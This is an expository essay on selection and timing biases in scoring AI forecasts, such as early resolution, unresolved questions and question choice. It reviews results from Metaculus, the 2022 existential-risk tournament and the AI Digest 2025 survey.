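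Filters that operate after the forecast are harder to deal with. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who expects to be judged only if a disaster happens gains by exaggerating its probability. The forecaster can therefore allow for such a filter only by giving a dishonest forecast.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, measured the effect in a simulation. They generated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. A second knew only the overall average and always said 0. A third, the "extremist", added 2.5 to the perfect forecast. They scored all three on every case and again on only the highest 5% of outcomes.

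| Forecaster | Average miss, all cases | Average miss, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always says 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The deliberately biased forecaster is more accurate than the perfect one on extreme outcomes. The noise in the simulation has twice the variance of the predictable part, so when an outcome is very high, most of its height is usually luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the biased forecast averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the perfect forecaster consistently underestimates high outcomes.

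Lerch and colleagues and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* both recommend sorting cases by forecast instead of outcome to avoid this bias. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to a hundred AI developments and 80% to another hundred, and twenty of the first group and eighty of the second happen. Grouped by forecast, the record is perfectly calibrated. But an article covering only the 100 developments that happened would report an average forecast of 68% and make the forecasts look much too low, while an article covering only the 100 that didn't happen would report an average of 32% and make them look too high.

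### Evidence from quizzes

Psychologists testing whether people overestimate their own knowledge showed how much the choice of questions matters. In the standard experiment, people choose between two answers and state their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. By the 1980s, many studies had found overconfidence, and neither warnings nor rewards reduced it much.

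Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the choice of questions caused the measured error. They argued that people answer by using clues that usually work. For example, when only one of two West German cities had a football team in the top division, that city was the larger one in 91% of cases. Someone who relies on this clue and states 91% confidence will be calibrated over pairs drawn at random. Quiz writers prefer questions that mislead people, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). The same clues fail more often on such questions, even though the person's judgment is sound.

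They gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 97 new participants and a new draw of cities.

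| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Chosen, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

The same people were badly overconfident on one set of questions and nearly calibrated on the other. In the first experiment, the researchers also warned half the students about overconfidence, which had no visible effect. They offered half the students a chance to win 20 marks or a bottle of champagne, which if anything made them more confident.

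To check whether the subject matter caused the difference, the researchers picked 50 city questions that students had found as hard as the general-knowledge ones. Overconfidence returned in full on these questions. This rules out the idea that people are simply better calibrated about cities. But picking questions because people got them wrong is itself selection on the outcome, and would make any group look overconfident.

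The students also estimated how many answers they had got right in each block of 50. On average, their estimates were about one answer too low for the chosen questions and about nine too low for the random city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to the students' experience of quizzes, which had taught them to expect trick questions. The students didn't apply this lesson when they stated their confidence in individual answers. If forecasters are similar, they may know that question writers favour certain outcomes and still fail to adjust their individual forecasts.

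Across many studies, people were more overconfident on chosen questions than on randomly drawn ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 95 samples with chosen questions and 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined population. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people answered 64% of the chosen questions correctly and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was therefore 0.09 for the chosen questions and 0.01 for the random ones, each with a margin of 0.02. The reviewers counted a sample as chosen unless the original study clearly described random sampling. Some of the 95 may therefore have been close to random, so the true difference may be larger.

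The choice of materials affects other findings too, though not all. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe an experiment by Anders Winman on hindsight bias, the false belief that one would have known the answer all along. With chosen questions, 14 of 20 participants were more accurate in hindsight than in foresight, compared with only 3 of 20 with random questions. In studies of how professionals weigh evidence, San Diego judges setting bail seemed to use three kinds of information in made-up cases but only one in court, while arbitrators in pay disputes weighed the evidence similarly in made-up and real cases.

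### Were the random questions merely easier?

Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin raised the main objection in 1992. People usually appear more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. In the first experiment, students got about 72% of the random city questions right and 53% of the others, so overconfidence may have vanished because the random questions were easier, rather than because they were randomly sampled. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on questions about American states when people got only about half right.

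Juslin and colleagues replied by comparing samples of equal difficulty. They matched the 12 random samples with fewer than 70% correct answers to 29 chosen samples, and both groups averaged 65% correct. Overconfidence was 0.10 in the chosen samples and 0.05 in the random ones, so difficulty cannot account for the whole difference between the groups. But half the overconfidence remained with random questions, so this comparison doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, that random sampling eliminates overconfidence.

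The remaining 0.05 may be partly an illusion. Imagine a perfectly calibrated person who takes several ten-question tests and is 70% confident of every answer. On one test this person happens to get five right and seems 20 points overconfident. On another the score is nine and the person seems 20 points underconfident. Anyone who labels the first test "hard" and the second "easy" will discover a hard-easy effect made entirely of luck. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, put this in general terms. If *d* is the share of correct answers on a test and *f* is average confidence, overconfidence is *f* − *d*, and

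Cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = Cov(*d*, *f*) − Var(*d*).

The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence tends to fall as the share of correct answers rises, appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than that share does. Merkle showed that nearly all realistic judges meet this condition, including those who are perfectly calibrated on every question. The effect is therefore poor evidence of a flaw in anyone's thinking. Sorting tests by how well people did on them also selects on the outcome.

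Measuring difficulty on half of the answers and overconfidence on the other half removes part of the illusion. Juslin and colleagues did this for 17 random samples from their own laboratory and also corrected for random errors in how people use the confidence scale. Before the corrections, difficulty accounted for 51% of the variation in overconfidence between samples. Afterwards it accounted for 6%, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They advised caution because each correction rests on assumptions and the errors could add up.

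A more direct test is to draw easy and hard questions by the same random procedure. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, reports two attempts from around 1990. The first failed because German students were expected to find American cities harder than German ones but got 76% right on both. For the second, Hoffrage paired famous people at random and asked 100 students either who was born earlier or who lived longer. They got 73.5% of the birth questions right and 57.1% of the lifespan questions. Overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easier questions and 5.2 on the harder ones. The difference in difficulty was almost as large as in the 1991 experiment, but overconfidence changed by about 2 points, compared with nearly 15 in 1991.

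### Question writers without an answer key

The quiz experiments are an imperfect guide to forecasting because the quiz writers could look up the answers. Someone who knows that Rome is farther north than New York can ask about the two cities because the answer will fool people, but someone asking for the top benchmark score at the end of next year can't choose the question for that reason. Gigerenzer and colleagues made this point about an earlier study that compared quiz questions with predictions of upcoming basketball games. People got fewer of the basketball predictions right but were less overconfident about them. The earlier researchers could hardly have picked games that would mislead people, since "only with clairvoyance could one select these predictions for percentage correct".

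People who write questions about AI mostly choose them by features that forecasters can see. The subject, threshold, source and deadline are in the text of the question, and the news that prompted it is usually public. Choosing many questions about benchmarks therefore won't make a perfect forecaster look biased. If benchmark results in the scored questions came two years earlier than forecast, then forecasters did underestimate progress on benchmarks, apart from luck. The average error becomes misleading when someone applies it to a population with a different mix of developments.

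The same reasoning applies to the filtering of Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers chose questions based on how models had already performed on them, and they published the procedure, so a careful forecaster could allow for the selection.

Question writers can also choose topics on which they expect forecasters to do badly. Suppose a writer believes that the crowd is too sceptical about robots and posts ten questions on them to prove it. If the writer is right and the evidence is public, the errors are genuine but the record contains too many of them. If the writer is wrong, the ten questions will show that forecasters did well on robots.

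One remaining exception is that some question writers may know things that forecasters don't, especially if they work at AI companies. The other is that some filters operate after the forecasts are in, when the outcome can affect which questions count. Annulment is one of these filters, but it probably does limited harm. If 8% of yes-or-no questions are annulled and 30% of the rest resolve Yes, the true share of Yes answers must be between about 28% and 36%, however the annulled questions would have resolved. Scoring date questions before their deadlines could do much more harm, because it counts the early events and leaves out the late ones.

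## Which questions resolve first and which misses are remembered

A date question resolves as soon as its event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the question stays open until the end of its range, which may be decades away. Scoring only the resolved questions before then leaves out the late events. This surprisingly-early bias can make perfect forecasts appear to predict events much too late.

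### The arithmetic of early resolution

Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's outcome percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose this forecaster predicts when many events will happen, and somebody checks the results on a day by which the forecaster gave each event a probability *F* of having happened. The events that have happened by then are those with outcome percentiles no higher than *F*, so the percentiles of the resolved questions spread evenly from 0 to *F*.

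If *F* is 30%, then 25/30 (83%) of the resolved questions fall before the forecaster's 25th percentile. All of them fall before the median, although nothing is wrong with the forecasts. The table gives results for other values of *F*.

| Probability of having happened by the check | Resolved before the 25th percentile | Resolved before the median | Average outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 5 |
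| 30% | 83% | 100% | 15 |
| 60% | 42% | 83% | 30 |
| 90% | 28% | 56% | 45 |
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 50 |

In the hypothetical forecast of transformative AI, past date questions had resolved at the 30th percentile on average, and recalibration moved the median from 2045 to 2036. The 60% row shows that a perfect forecaster would have the same average if the questions were checked at the 60% point. Scoring the questions too soon could therefore account for the whole nine-year correction.

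The bias shrinks as questions age, but it takes a long time to disappear for questions about distant events. In mid-2026, the Metaculus community's median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was June 2028, and the middle half of its distribution ran from November 2026 to March 2032. If such a system appears in 2027, the question will be recorded as an event that came early, but if it takes until 2035, there will be nothing to score for years.

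Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how long an infection takes to produce symptoms during an outbreak. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) calls it right truncation. The longer delays haven't finished, so short ones are over-represented and the average comes out too low. The guide distinguishes this from right censoring, where researchers know that a case exists and that its delay is longer than some minimum. Unresolved AI questions are censored, since anyone can look them up and see that the event hasn't happened yet, but an analyst who downloads only the resolved questions truncates the data.

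An analyst who keeps the open questions can test the forecasts fairly in two ways. The first is to add up *F* for all the questions and compare the total with the number of events that happened. The second is to divide each resolved question's outcome percentile by its *F*. For a calibrated forecaster, these adjusted percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 again. For example, an event at the 20th percentile of a forecast with an *F* of 30% has an adjusted percentile of 67, so it came rather late for an event that had to happen before the check.

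### Yes-or-no questions with a deadline

A question such as "Will this happen before 2035?" can resolve Yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 30% to each of 100 developments over ten years, and three of them happen every year. After two years, six questions have resolved, all of them Yes. After ten years, 30 have resolved Yes and 70 have resolved No, which matches the forecast.

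In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) tested this with a simulation of 100,000 events. Each event had its own random timing and deadline, and an imaginary forecaster knew the exact probability that it would happen before its deadline. Lehmann checked the record at ten evenly spaced moments. At the first nine, the events had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, the forecasts matched the frequencies.

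The same thing happens outside simulations, with earthquake forecasts. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. Earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck Ridgecrest in 2019, in an area where the survey had put the 30-year chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. This makes the forecast look poor, but for most of the places where nothing has happened, the forecast period doesn't end until 2038. Lehmann suggests that people who can't wait could assume a constant yearly risk. Then 10% over 30 years is about 4% over the first 11, and an evaluator could compare such figures with what happened across the state by 2019.

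Lehmann also measured the bias on Metaculus, using all 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had resolved by August 2024, with 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people. Of these questions, 35 (1.7%) had a scheduled resolution date after August 2024. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). An increase of about that size is expected, because if 30% of the other 1,983 questions resolved Yes, adding 35 more Yeses would raise the share to 31.2%.

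An average shift of 1.47 points is too small to explain a large directional error. But that average covers every subject on Metaculus, and most of the questions had short deadlines. The distortion is far worse in a set of mostly long-range questions, and AI date questions are often long-range.

The remedy is to score only questions whose scheduled resolution dates have passed, whether or not they resolved early. Lehmann notes that Metaculus already adjusts for the bias in its public track record. People who make their own lists of AI questions have to adjust for it themselves.

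This filter can exclude useful evidence. A Metaculus question from July 2024 asked when an AI system would first score at least 85% on the original ARC reasoning benchmark, and it resolved on 20 December 2024. Its four forecasters had a combined median of July 2026 and a 25th percentile of June 2025, so the event came well before they expected it. Because the scheduled resolution date is 1 January 2200, a strict filter would keep this question out of the record for another 173 years.

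Lehmann's preferred solution is to collect a probability for every date, which date questions already do. An evaluator can then choose a day in advance and score what each forecast implied about that day. The forecast for this question implied a 50% chance that a system would reach 85% by 8 July 2026, and the answer was Yes. Date questions still open that day would count as Nos. The outcome percentile of the 85% result was below 25, and dividing it by that 0.5 probability gives an adjusted figure below 50. After the adjustment, the event still looks early, but much less so than it did from the raw percentile.

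The same selection can make AI forecasting systems look more accurate than they are. Researchers often test these systems on past questions whose answers are already known. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, since otherwise the traveller couldn't know it yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set gave away their answers because they had resolved early. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" In another test set, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Their remedy, which resembles Lehmann's, is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

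### The date questions of 2021

In 2021 Metaculus had 41 questions about when AI events would happen, seven of which had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the community had expected, and five came before the 25th percentile of its forecast. These figures use the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer had become obvious. The results made it seem that forecasters were badly underestimating how quickly AI would advance.

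Counting the open questions gives the opposite impression. The table groups all 41 by the community's probability, at the time of the count, that the event would happen. The expected number is calculated as if each probability lay in the middle of its band.

| Forecast probability | Questions | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
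| 25–50% | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | unclear | 3 |

The 11 forecasts of at least 25% implied about seven events, but only four had happened. The bottom row is hard to interpret because its 30 forecasts may have ranged from below 1% to nearly 25%.

The table also shows why the resolved questions looked so early. Three of the seven events had been given less than a 25% chance of happening by then, so they had to fall before the 25th percentile. Another had been given less than 50%, so it had to fall before the median. Only the remaining three could have come after the median, and one did.

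The evidence weakly suggests that forecasters were expecting too much of AI. If the 11 outcomes were independent and the probabilities were in the middle of their bands, a calibrated community would see four or fewer events about 3% of the time. With every probability at the bottom of its band, the figure is about 20%. Progress in AI affects many questions at once, which makes a run of misses in one direction even more likely. Some commenters also thought that one of the open questions with a forecast above 75% should already have resolved. Counting it would raise the four events to five.

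The count dates from before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so it doesn't measure how forecasters handled the progress that followed. It is useful today as a lesson in method, because the same forecasts supported opposite conclusions depending on whether the open questions were included.

Records on other subjects also suggest that forecasters expect too many events. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examined 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts, and 798 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On both sites, events happened less often than predicted, and the gap seemed to grow with the time left until a question resolved. One possible reason is that people hesitate to give a very low probability to something that sounds plausible and has years to come true. Surprisingly-early bias makes events look more frequent than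 they are, so it cannot have produced this gap. If the data contain any of that bias, the true gap is wider.

### Questions that nobody settles

A question can stay out of the record long after its deadline because nobody has resolved it. In 2021, someone who had written many of the AI questions on Metaculus planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but eighteen months later this still hadn't happened. Metaculus had 259 AI questions at the time of the count, so the backlog could have been up to about 15% of them.

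A gap of that size allows very different conclusions. Suppose 60 yes-or-no questions have resolved, 18 of them Yes, and 40 more are overdue. The published share of Yeses is 30%, but the share among all 100 could be from 18% to 58%.

The overdue questions probably include more Nos than Yeses. When a widely watched event happens, forecasters notice and ask for their scores, but for a No, somebody has to come back after the deadline and confirm that the event didn't happen. If so, slow resolution has the same effect as surprisingly-early bias and makes AI progress look faster relative to the forecasts. The disputed date question is a possible counterexample, because the event may have happened without the question resolving. This could be common for obscure benchmarks, where a system may be good enough but nobody submits the result.

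Metaculus warns against vaguely designed questions that have no clear way to resolve No, leaving Yes and annulment as the only realistic outcomes. An invented example is whether any company secretly trained a model above a certain size in 2026. A leak could prove that one did, but no available evidence could prove that none did. If such questions are annulled whenever no leak appears, every scored one resolves Yes, and even a forecaster who gave accurate probabilities will seem to have set them too low. Metaculus also describes the opposite imbalance, in which a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No, and it accepts some of these questions provided that both answers remain possible.

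Some questions close without a usable answer. A Metaculus question from 2021 asked when the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, would award its silver medal for passing the Turing test. The median forecast was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in March 2025, so none of its five forecasters received a score. In December 2024, a more popular Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to new predictions but was still unresolved, with 791 forecasters and a community forecast of 60%.

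Better drafting may reduce these losses. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their machine-written questions should be annulled, about half the historical rate on Metaculus. But the margin of error runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the two rates may not really differ.

### Misses that people remember

Most people never see a full set of scored questions. They hear about a forecast after something dramatic has happened and somebody looks up what the experts had said. Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, an "extremist" forecaster beat a perfect one when only extreme outcomes were scored.

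Press coverage of the 2008 financial crisis celebrated the few economists who had predicted a crash, under headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". Forecasters can also face criminal punishment. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

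*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* gives a simpler example from a supermarket. If a product sold nothing on a given day, its sales forecast was too high, because nobody can forecast fewer than zero sales. Likewise, any forecast below 100% was too low for an AI breakthrough that happened.

A famous miss is weak evidence that forecasts were too low if someone found it by searching for misses. Suppose forecasters gave a 5% chance to each of 200 possible breakthroughs, and the true chance of each was either 5% or 15%. A breakthrough picked at random is three times as likely to have happened if the true chance was 15%, so finding that it happened is evidence that the forecasts were too low. But someone who searches the list for a breakthrough that happened will almost certainly find one in either case, so finding one is almost no evidence. The useful evidence is the number that happened,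 which would be about 10 if the true chance was 5% and about 30 if it was 15%.

The Olympiad forecasts, which people often cite as proof that experts underestimate AI, are famous partly because of how they turned out. They are therefore weaker evidence than the same misses would be in a list of forecasts drawn up beforehand, though they may well have been too cautious.

People may still have good reason to care most about dramatic outcomes. Lerch and colleagues point to scoring rules that give these outcomes extra weight without rewarding exaggeration. One such rule counts only some of the thresholds in the continuous ranked probability score. For the invented Harrow test, an evaluator could score every forecast using only the thresholds above 90%, including forecasts for years when no system came close. A forecaster who always predicted a leap to 95% would then lose points in all the ordinary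 years.

### When forecasters respond to the timing

The timing of resolution can also change what people forecast. Metaculus gives the example of the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve early only as Yes. If the platform averaged scores only up to the day of resolution, a forecaster could game them by starting near 100% and going lower as the deadline approached. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Someone who forecast 80% throughout, on a question that resolved Yes a fifth of the way through, gets a fifth of the 68 points they would have earned had it resolved Yes on schedule.

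This rule doesn't remove a preference for early rewards. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, showed that even a proper scoring rule encourages dishonest answers if the score arrives as soon as the event happens and the forecaster cares more about the near future. Let *q* be the forecaster's true probability that an event will happen by the deadline, and *s* the part of *q* that falls in an early period. If an early score matters 1 + *r* times as much as a later one, the forecaster's best answer under the Brier score is

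*p* = (*q* + *rs*) / (1 + *rs*).

A forecaster might think an AI milestone has a 20% chance of arriving this year and a 20% chance of arriving next year, and give this year's scores 1.5 times the weight of next year's. Their honest forecast that it will arrive by the end of next year is 40%, but the forecast with the best expected weighted score is 0.5/1.1, or about 45%.

Hoga and Lehmann tested whether real forecasters behave this way by sorting Metaculus's yes-or-no questions by hand. They compared 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. They included only questions whose deadlines had passed, which avoids surprisingly-early bias. When any of 202 active forecasters said 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the others 17.1%. According to the fitted model, an event with a true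 chance of 30% received an average forecast of 32.9% if its date was fixed and 36.4% if it could happen at any time. The difference remained when they compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic.

The pattern is clearer than its explanation. Forecasters may believe that the world changes faster than it does, which would also make their forecasts too high for events without a fixed date. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a small number of questions asking whether something would *not* happen. This is evidence against a general lean towards Yes, but it doesn't rule out a mistaken belief in rapid change, which would also lower those forecasts.

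Either explanation matters for the AI record because it pushes forecasts earlier, while surprisingly-early bias, which comes from early resolution, makes sound forecasts look too slow. Impatient forecasters state earlier dates than they really believe. If AI milestones arrive even before those dates, the forecasters' real expectations were later still, and the record understates how far they underestimate AI.

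The size of this effect for AI is unknown. AI questions made up only 2% of the fixed-date predictions and 3% of the others, and half of all the forecasts covered no more than 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow over longer periods, but this is hard to check because sorting past questions by how long their events took to happen would reintroduce surprisingly-early bias. The events with the shortest waits are mostly those that came sooner than expected.

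## What scored AI forecasts show, by type of question

Well over a hundred AI questions now have answers. Most asked for a number or a yes-or-no outcome by a fixed date, which limits the distortion from early resolution. They come from a few data sets with different organisers, forecasters and subjects. Taken as a whole, the Metaculus questions that analysts scored up to mid-2023 show no sign that forecasters underestimated AI, and some suggest that they overestimated it. Data sets scored since then contain very large underestimates, especially for mathematics and company revenue. Differences in question type explain a good part of this contrast.

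### The Metaculus record up to 2023

The 2021 count of AI questions on Metaculus, which gave contradictory results for date questions, also covered 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline. All of them ran for less than a year, and half for no more than 77 days. The community's forecasts a quarter of the way through each question's run implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, but only 11 did.

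If the outcomes had been independent and the forecasts calibrated, 11 or fewer events would have occurred about 2.5% of the time. This is fragile evidence that forecasters expected too much of AI. Forecasters at the 25th percentile of the community, who were more sceptical than the median, expected 13.7 events, and if their probabilities were calibrated, 11 or fewer would occur one time in four. The outcomes were also not independent, because they depended on the general pace of AI progress. The Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what perfectly calibrated forecasters would have expected with the same probabilities, so it did not reveal a bias in either direction.

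The 16 numeric questions in the count split evenly, with eight results faster than forecast and eight slower, but the forecasts were overconfident. Only two results landed in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, so few would have landed there only about 0.2% of the time. Both of those results were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic. Some of the other misses had little to do with AI research. For example, Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, and scores on some benchmarks hardly moved, apparently because nobody had tried to improve them.

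In 2023 Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions, 64 yes-or-no and 88 numeric. They covered AI capabilities but also funding, legislation, company strategy, export bans, hardware and the popularity of research fields. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207, 17% better than always answering 50%. On the numeric questions, its continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, 44% better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the permitted range.

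The reviewers did not test whether the forecasts were biased in one direction, but they simulated the effect of luck. They found that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time. The score is therefore compatible with excellent calibration but doesn't prove it. Metaculus also warned that a good record on such a mix of questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

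*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) breaks the errors down by subject. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament, which had cash prizes, in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and between 25 and 100 people had forecast each one. Prieto reversed questions where necessary so that a high outcome percentile always meant faster progress than forecast. Across all 69 questions, the percentiles were spread about as evenly as a calibrated forecaster's would be.

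The four subject groups looked quite different:

- on benchmarks, forecasters underestimated progress;
- on computing hardware, such as the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, they overestimated it;
- on the number of papers in various research fields, they overestimated it too;
- on economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, they were slightly too high, but chance could explain the gap.

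The tournament showed no overall bias partly because of its mix of questions. The errors on benchmarks and on other subjects roughly cancelled, and a tournament with a much larger share of benchmark questions would have suggested that forecasters underestimate AI.

Prieto doubted that every question measured AI progress. The top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the best don't have the graphics chips that AI training relies on. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Some of the "world" questions were therefore poor measures of either AI progress or change in the world, which weakens the results as evidence that AI advances quickly on tests while the world lags behind.

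When forecasts were too high, they were usually far too high. The true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. Accuracy did not get worse as the time between a question's closing and its resolution grew. An earlier series of 34 questions, for top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, also showed no overall tendency to forecast too high or too low, but it was too small to divide by subject.

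Another experiment from these years suggests that the benchmark result was not limited to Metaculus volunteers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low, and actual scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of their forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself came closest, while superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were furthest off.

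### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether short-run accuracy is related to forecasts of existential risk. AI benchmarks were a small part of this plan.

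By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
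| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question asked for a date, so it is among the scored questions only because the gold medal came early. Without it, the averages are 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. If we treat each figure as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, and assume the three tests were independent, a calibrated group would average as low as the experts about 12% of the time and as low as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time. But the same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the evidence of miscalibration is weak for the experts and only moderately strong for the superforecasters.

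By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

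The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did on all six of these questions. This made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The two subjects had different experts, because the institute compares forecasts within each person's field. The AI results don't by themselves show that experts have better judgment, since general optimism about technology would have produced the same advantage.

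Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat either a simple rule that predicted no change or one that predicted current trends would continue. The institute attributes this to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would probably have done worse on a question set made up of AI benchmarks. Accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-run risk.

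### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the turn of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast the coming year. According to an Epoch AI analysis written with the organisers, the survey was meant to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, rapidly become more capable and create serious dangers. About half the questions therefore concerned benchmarks related to AI research. The rest dealt with dangerous capabilities, revenue and public opinion.

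The 421 forecasters were mostly sympathetic to this worldview. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
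|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
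| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven medians were too low, though two of them only barely. Even if every forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of seven would be too low 23% of the time. The sizes of the misses are more informative than their directions. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench, and only 58% for revenue.

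Epoch AI suggests two reasons why the Cybench forecasts were so wrong, based on the few dozen written explanations. Some forecasters relied on a sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because evidence of hacking ability might bring unwelcome scrutiny. The second group was forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what their systems could do, so its error is weak evidence of how well forecasters understand AI progress.

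The revenue question gave forecasters an outdated baseline. The organisers' figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total was closer to $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast was 3.4 times the $4.7 billion baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline accounts for roughly two fifths of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

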